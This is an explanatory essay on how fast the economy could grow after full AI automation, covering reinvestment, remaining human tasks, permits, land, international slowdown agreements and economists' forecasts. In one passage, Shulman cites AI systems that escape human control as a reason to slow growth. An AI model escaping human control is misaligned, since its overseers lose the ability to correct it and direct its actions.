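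Binder expects competition to push saving up. He imagines two equal countries that could each grow at a rate of 0.80 a year by reinvesting all their output. One does so, and the other reinvests half. The first would produce slightly more than twice as much as the second after two years and about 55 times as much after ten, when the world's growth rate would be close to the first country's. Every country has to consume something, but one that kept its consumption at today's level would soon be reinvesting nearly all its output.

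Trammell applied similar reasoning to individuals. People who always want more capital save the most, so they could eventually own most of it. He acknowledged that this hasn't happened so far, because heirs spend fortunes and foundations give them away. The argument is more convincing for countries, which don't leave their wealth to heirs and may keep accumulating capital because they fear each other's armies.

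Growth could be fast even at ordinary saving rates if AI workers were cheap enough. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, calculate how much an economy would have to save to grow 30% a year without any new technology. If the hardware to replace one worker costs $15,000, the economy would have to save about 20% of its output, similar to past saving rates in Western countries. It would have to save 46% if the hardware costs $50,000, and 100% if it costs $150,000. These figures leave out robot bodies and wear on the hardware, so the real requirements would be higher.

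### Who would buy the output?

Production can grow without a human customer for every product. A steelworks can sell to a toolmaker, which sells to a robot factory, which sells robots to the steelworks. This can continue as long as the owners want more capacity, whether for later consumption, military strength or wealth for its own sake.

People who lost their wages would buy less, but this alone wouldn't shrink the economy. Alex Imas, director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind, told Patel that the economy would collapse only if the owners of capital wanted nothing more and also stopped investing. He considers this very unlikely while new technology keeps making investment profitable. People without wages would still depend on savings or government payments.

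People would also keep wanting more goods for at least the first few doublings of output. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, or over three doublings. He estimates that an economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months, so reaching that level would take at least five and a half years.

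After that, demand would depend on new products. Trammell gave the example of a Mongolian centuries ago trying to predict what people would buy once machines made everything. This person might have expected people to get enough yogurt, yurts and horses, then spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people found new things to buy, and singers still receive only a tiny share of spending. This suggests that demand can keep growing over centuries, but not that people could invent enough new products if output doubled every few months.

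In the short run, shortages are more likely than a lack of buyers. Binder expects investors to outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers, which would raise the prices of physical goods. Houses and cars might then cost more for several years before the new factories made them cheaper, and voters could turn against the expansion.

### When people still do one task in 20

Suppose making a product takes 100 tasks of equal length, each with one worker. Machines take over 95 of them, and all 100 tasks remain necessary in fixed proportions. The five remaining workers can keep up with the present level of output, so it can only rise if others join them. Binder's 20-fold limit assumes that all 95 displaced workers can learn the remaining tasks. If only some can, people hold production back much sooner:

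| Displaced workers who can do the remaining tasks | Growth before people limit output | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 0 |
| 10% | 2.9-fold | 1.5 |
| 50% | 10.5-fold | 3.4 |
| All | 20-fold | 4.3 |

If output doubled every year, these tasks would therefore start to limit growth somewhere between immediately and a little over four years later. After that, each doubling would require either halving the human work per product or having machines take over the remaining tasks. Binder expects machines to take them over before the 20-fold limit, but this is a prediction about technology, not a result of his growth model.

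Fixed proportions are the most pessimistic assumption, because cheap machine work can often replace some human work. A hospital with unlimited scans and tests may need less of a doctor's time per patient, for example. Erdil and Besiroglu allow for this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If machines can do unlimited amounts of the automated work and people move freely to the rest, output can grow by a factor of

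f^(−1/(1−σ))

where f is the share of tasks that people still do. This gives the following limits:

| Tasks that people still do | σ = 0 (fixed proportions) | σ = 1/3 | σ ≈ 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20-fold | 89-fold | 36,000-fold |
| 10% | 10-fold | 32-fold | 3,200-fold |
| 25% | 4-fold | 8-fold | 128-fold |

Erdil and Besiroglu consider a σ of about 0.7 realistic, but they base it partly on how easily capital replaces labour across the whole economy. The figure may be far too high for a factory where extra steel can't replace a missing repair. A limit of 36,000-fold is well beyond what Earth's energy supply could support, but a quarter of tasks with a σ of 1/3 could stall growth after only three doublings.

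It also matters which tasks remain. Binder points out that robots can multiply whether or not AI replaces babysitters, doctors or lawyers. Machine production can keep doubling if the remaining 5% consists of childcare and live music, but a repair that every power station needs would hold up all of industry.

People may well prefer humans to provide some services. In one of Imas's experiments, participants paid more for a unique art print by a person than for one by AI, but the price gap shrank when the artist made 500 copies. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, Shulman, a researcher, doubts that such preferences would cover much of the economy. He argues that parents could come to accept even a robot nanny, because it would be available day and night and have experience from millions of children. Whether or not he is right, these preferences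 would have little effect on how fast factories multiply.

Firms would have a growing incentive to remove human steps from production. Patel notes that people would be hard to fit into a process designed for AI systems that work thousands of times faster. One slow approval could leave a whole factory idle. But better engineering can't remove approvals that the law requires a person to give.

### Permits, land and local opposition

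Waiting for a permit needn't slow growth much, because a company can apply early and use its machines elsewhere in the meantime. A limit on the number of permits would slow it far more. If a region has 100 gigawatts of power stations and approves 10 gigawatts of new ones each year, the first doubling takes 10 years, the next 20 and the one after that 40, no matter how many robots are available to build them. For capacity to double every year, officials would have to approve 100 gigawatts in the first year and 200 in the second.

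Many rich places already restrict building tightly. Shulman notes that in New York and San Francisco, limits on construction have pushed house prices to several times the cost of building. But he expects other places to welcome the new industry, as Dubai and Chinese cities have welcomed rapid construction. A government would have a strong reason to allow robot factories if they could make its people a hundred times richer.

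If a small haven started with 1% of the world's industry and doubled it every year, it would match today's world industry in under seven years. But it would need enough land and energy, and would have to make or import every essential part. Other countries could slow it by refusing to sell it advanced chips, for example.

Opposition to new building would begin long before the land ran out, because much of the habitable land not yet built on is farmland or forest. Erdil and Besiroglu put built-up land at 1.5 million square kilometres out of about 100 million that are habitable, which leaves room for roughly six doublings if buildings spread in step with industry.

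Shulman thinks nuclear power, which opponents have held back for decades in many countries, is a poor comparison for robot production. A country that gave up nuclear power paid somewhat more for electricity and had more air pollution, but it didn't fall far behind its rivals. France couldn't use its reactors to power the whole world, whereas a country with self-reproducing factories could keep expanding and export what they made. He thinks nuclear weapons are a closer comparison, because the major powers all either built them or allied with a country that had them.

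Erdil and Besiroglu give the older example of Britain, which restricted the emigration of skilled workers and the export of machinery between the 1780s and the 1840s. Smugglers took out machines and blueprints anyway, and Parliament eventually repealed the laws. This is evidence that one country can't easily keep a valuable technology to itself. It is weaker evidence that a modern agreement among several powers would fail, because they could use satellites to spot large factories and power stations.

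### Would governments agree to slow down?

Governments could agree to slow growth without stopping it. Shulman told 80,000 Hours that he has reasonable hope the world wouldn't grow as fast as possible. Even a strong supporter of progress might accept an economy that doubled every year instead of every month, to leave more time to deal with new weapons or AI systems that escape human control. With yearly doublings, the economy would grow 16-fold between elections held every four years.

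Countries would also have to trust each other. Suppose they agree to double their industry every four years, but one secretly doubles its own every year. After six months, its industry is 30% larger than it would be under the agreement. After two years, it is nearly three times as large. Inspectors would therefore have to discover cheating within months, while the other countries could still respond. Physical growth leaves visible evidence, such as mines and power lines, but a better AI system can be much harder to detect.

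Binder doubts that a complete ban would last. If the United States gave up robots and China didn't, China would soon have a much larger industrial base. Even if both gave up robots, they would have to stop every other country from building or importing them. Countries would still be tempted to break the ban, because if production doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production.

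The same head start could also make governments more willing to agree to slow down. No country can be sure of winning the race, and one that expected to lose might threaten war. Shulman thinks a significant slowdown is possible if the great powers can reduce their fear of falling behind militarily. He thinks such an agreement would be far more demanding than past restrictions on nuclear power or genetically modified crops, which individual countries could impose alone.

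Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a summary of an interview with Binder, describes his result as roughly annual doubling even under heavy regulation. That description goes further than his calculations, because his estimates of building delays leave out permits. A regulator that limited the number of new power stations could make growth much slower than any rate in his tables.

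### What economists assume about automation

Forecasters can disagree about whether machines will be able to do all the work and about how fast output would grow if they could. One forecaster might give full automation a 20% chance by some date and rapid growth after it an 80% chance, which makes 16% overall. Another might reverse the two numbers and also get 16%. A robot that could run a machine shop unaided should raise the first forecaster's overall estimate a great deal and the second's only slightly, because the second already thought full automation likely.

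The economist Daron Acemoglu is often cited for the view that AI's effects will be small. Binder describes an analysis by a Nobel laureate, evidently Acemoglu, which estimated that AI would add about 1% to US GDP over a decade. According to Binder, the analysis essentially assumed that AI would stay at its 2023 level for those ten years. AI has already advanced well beyond that level, so the estimate is a weak guide even to the present decade. An economy that doubled every year would grow by 1% in about five days, but this doesn't contradict the estimate, because such growth assumes full automation and the analysis covers only limited automation.

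Binder argues that forecasts of slow growth are really forecasts that full automation won't happen. Shulman says this matches his conversations with economists. Several told him that explosive growth was impossible, but turned out to be assuming that AI would fail at many jobs people do. Some objected that a company would still need managers and marketing, but a fully capable AI could do those jobs too. Some of these economists later changed their views significantly.

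A large survey suggests that this explains only part of the disagreement. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, economists gave a 14% chance to a "rapid" scenario in which AI surpasses people at many cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Even in that scenario, the median economist expected US growth of 3.5% a year by 2050. AI experts expected 5.3%, according to Morningstar's *AI Isn't the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect*. The blog Bayesian Investor quotes the survey's finding that disagreement about the effects of a given level of AI explains more of the spread in 2030 growth forecasts than disagreement about AI progress.

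The rapid scenario falls short of full automation. Experts in the survey expected 55% of adults to be in the labour force in 2050, down from 62%, so they were probably not imagining an economy that could grow without workers. People who chose the same scenario may also have pictured quite different AI abilities. The survey shows that many economists expect modest growth even with very capable AI, but it doesn't directly test Binder's claim.

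GDP can also grow much more slowly than robot production. As a product gets cheaper, people may spend a smaller share of their income on it, as they have with food. This is part of what economists call the Baumol effect. If machine-made goods fell to 5% of spending, doubling their quantity in a year would add only about 4 percentage points to GDP growth. So a forecast of 5% GDP growth is compatible with robots doubling every year, though most economists who make such forecasts probably don't expect that.

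The forecasts and models cover a huge range:

| Estimate | Yearly growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Median of each group in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, for 2030 | 2.5% | 28 years |
| Economists, rapid AI progress, for 2050 | 3.5% | 20 years |
| AI experts, rapid AI progress, for 2050 | 5.3% | 13 years |
| Sevilla and Edelman of Epoch AI, for 2035 | 10% | 7.3 years |
| Erdil and Besiroglu's threshold for explosive growth | 30% | 2.6 years |
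| Binder's model of full automation, with consumption | 38% | about 2.2 years |
| Binder's model of full automation, with full reinvestment | 80% | 1.2 years |

The survey figures are forecasts for the United States, while Binder's are possible rates of physical growth after full automation. Jaime Sevilla and Yafah Edelman based their projection on trends in AI. They joked that economists would call 10% insanely high and AI researchers would call it insanely low.

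### Nine reasons to doubt explosive growth

Erdil and Besiroglu examine nine arguments against explosive growth, which they define as world output rising at least 30% above its previous peak in a single year. They estimate how likely each one is to prevent it:

| Argument | Chance that it prevents explosive growth |
|---|---|
| Regulation holds AI back | 10–33% |
| Land, energy or slow investment limits production | 10–33% |
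| Automation happens gradually over decades | 10–33% |
| AI systems are too unsafe or unreliable to use widely | 10–33% |
| Official statistics fail to record the growth | 10–33% |
| Research is harder than expected | 1–10% |
| People prefer goods and services made by people | 1–10% |
| Earlier technologies didn't speed up growth | 1–10% |
| Growth reaches fundamental physical limits | 1–10% |

Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that explosive growth this century is about as likely as not if AI that can do most or all human work arrives this century. No single argument against it seems decisive to them, but several moderate risks add up. If we take the middle of their probability range for each argument and treat the arguments as independent, the chance that none of them applies is only 24%. They expect a higher chance because the obstacles are related. For example, AI that is good enough to solve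 one bottleneck can probably solve others too.

Some of these obstacles matter less for robot production than for GDP. Regulation and scarce land would stop robots from multiplying, but poor statistics and a preference for human musicians wouldn't. Gradual automation could also spread the growth over decades, though Erdil and Besiroglu argue that the last tasks to be automated would bring the largest gains, because automating them removes the final bottlenecks.

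In *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, a reply to Binder, Grilo (2026) writes that Binder's work shows that an industrial explosion is possible but shows "very little about its likelihood". That is a fair criticism of the growth rates, which assume full automation. Binder also gives reasons to expect governments to permit such growth, but these are political arguments that his industrial data can't test.

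### Current forecasts for robots

Public forecasting questions cover robot sales and prices over the next few years, not how fast robots would multiply after full automation. One, Metaculus' *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot ...*, is about a robot that can learn new tasks from video and costs less than $20,000. In July 2026, 112 forecasters gave it a 74% chance, up from about 42–45% in October 2025. Such a robot would be cheaper than the one in Binder's model, but it might learn tasks from video and still be unable to do a factory worker's whole job.

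In October 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave Tesla an 18% chance of being able to mass-produce humanoids by the end of 2027. Their median date for American consumers to be able to buy Tesla's robot was May 2029.

The most optimistic forecast comes from only 23 forecasters, who expected sales of 3.47 million humanoids for household tasks before 2031 in Metaculus' *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally* (2024). IDC's prediction for 2030 implies total sales of only about a million humanoids for all uses from 2025 onwards.
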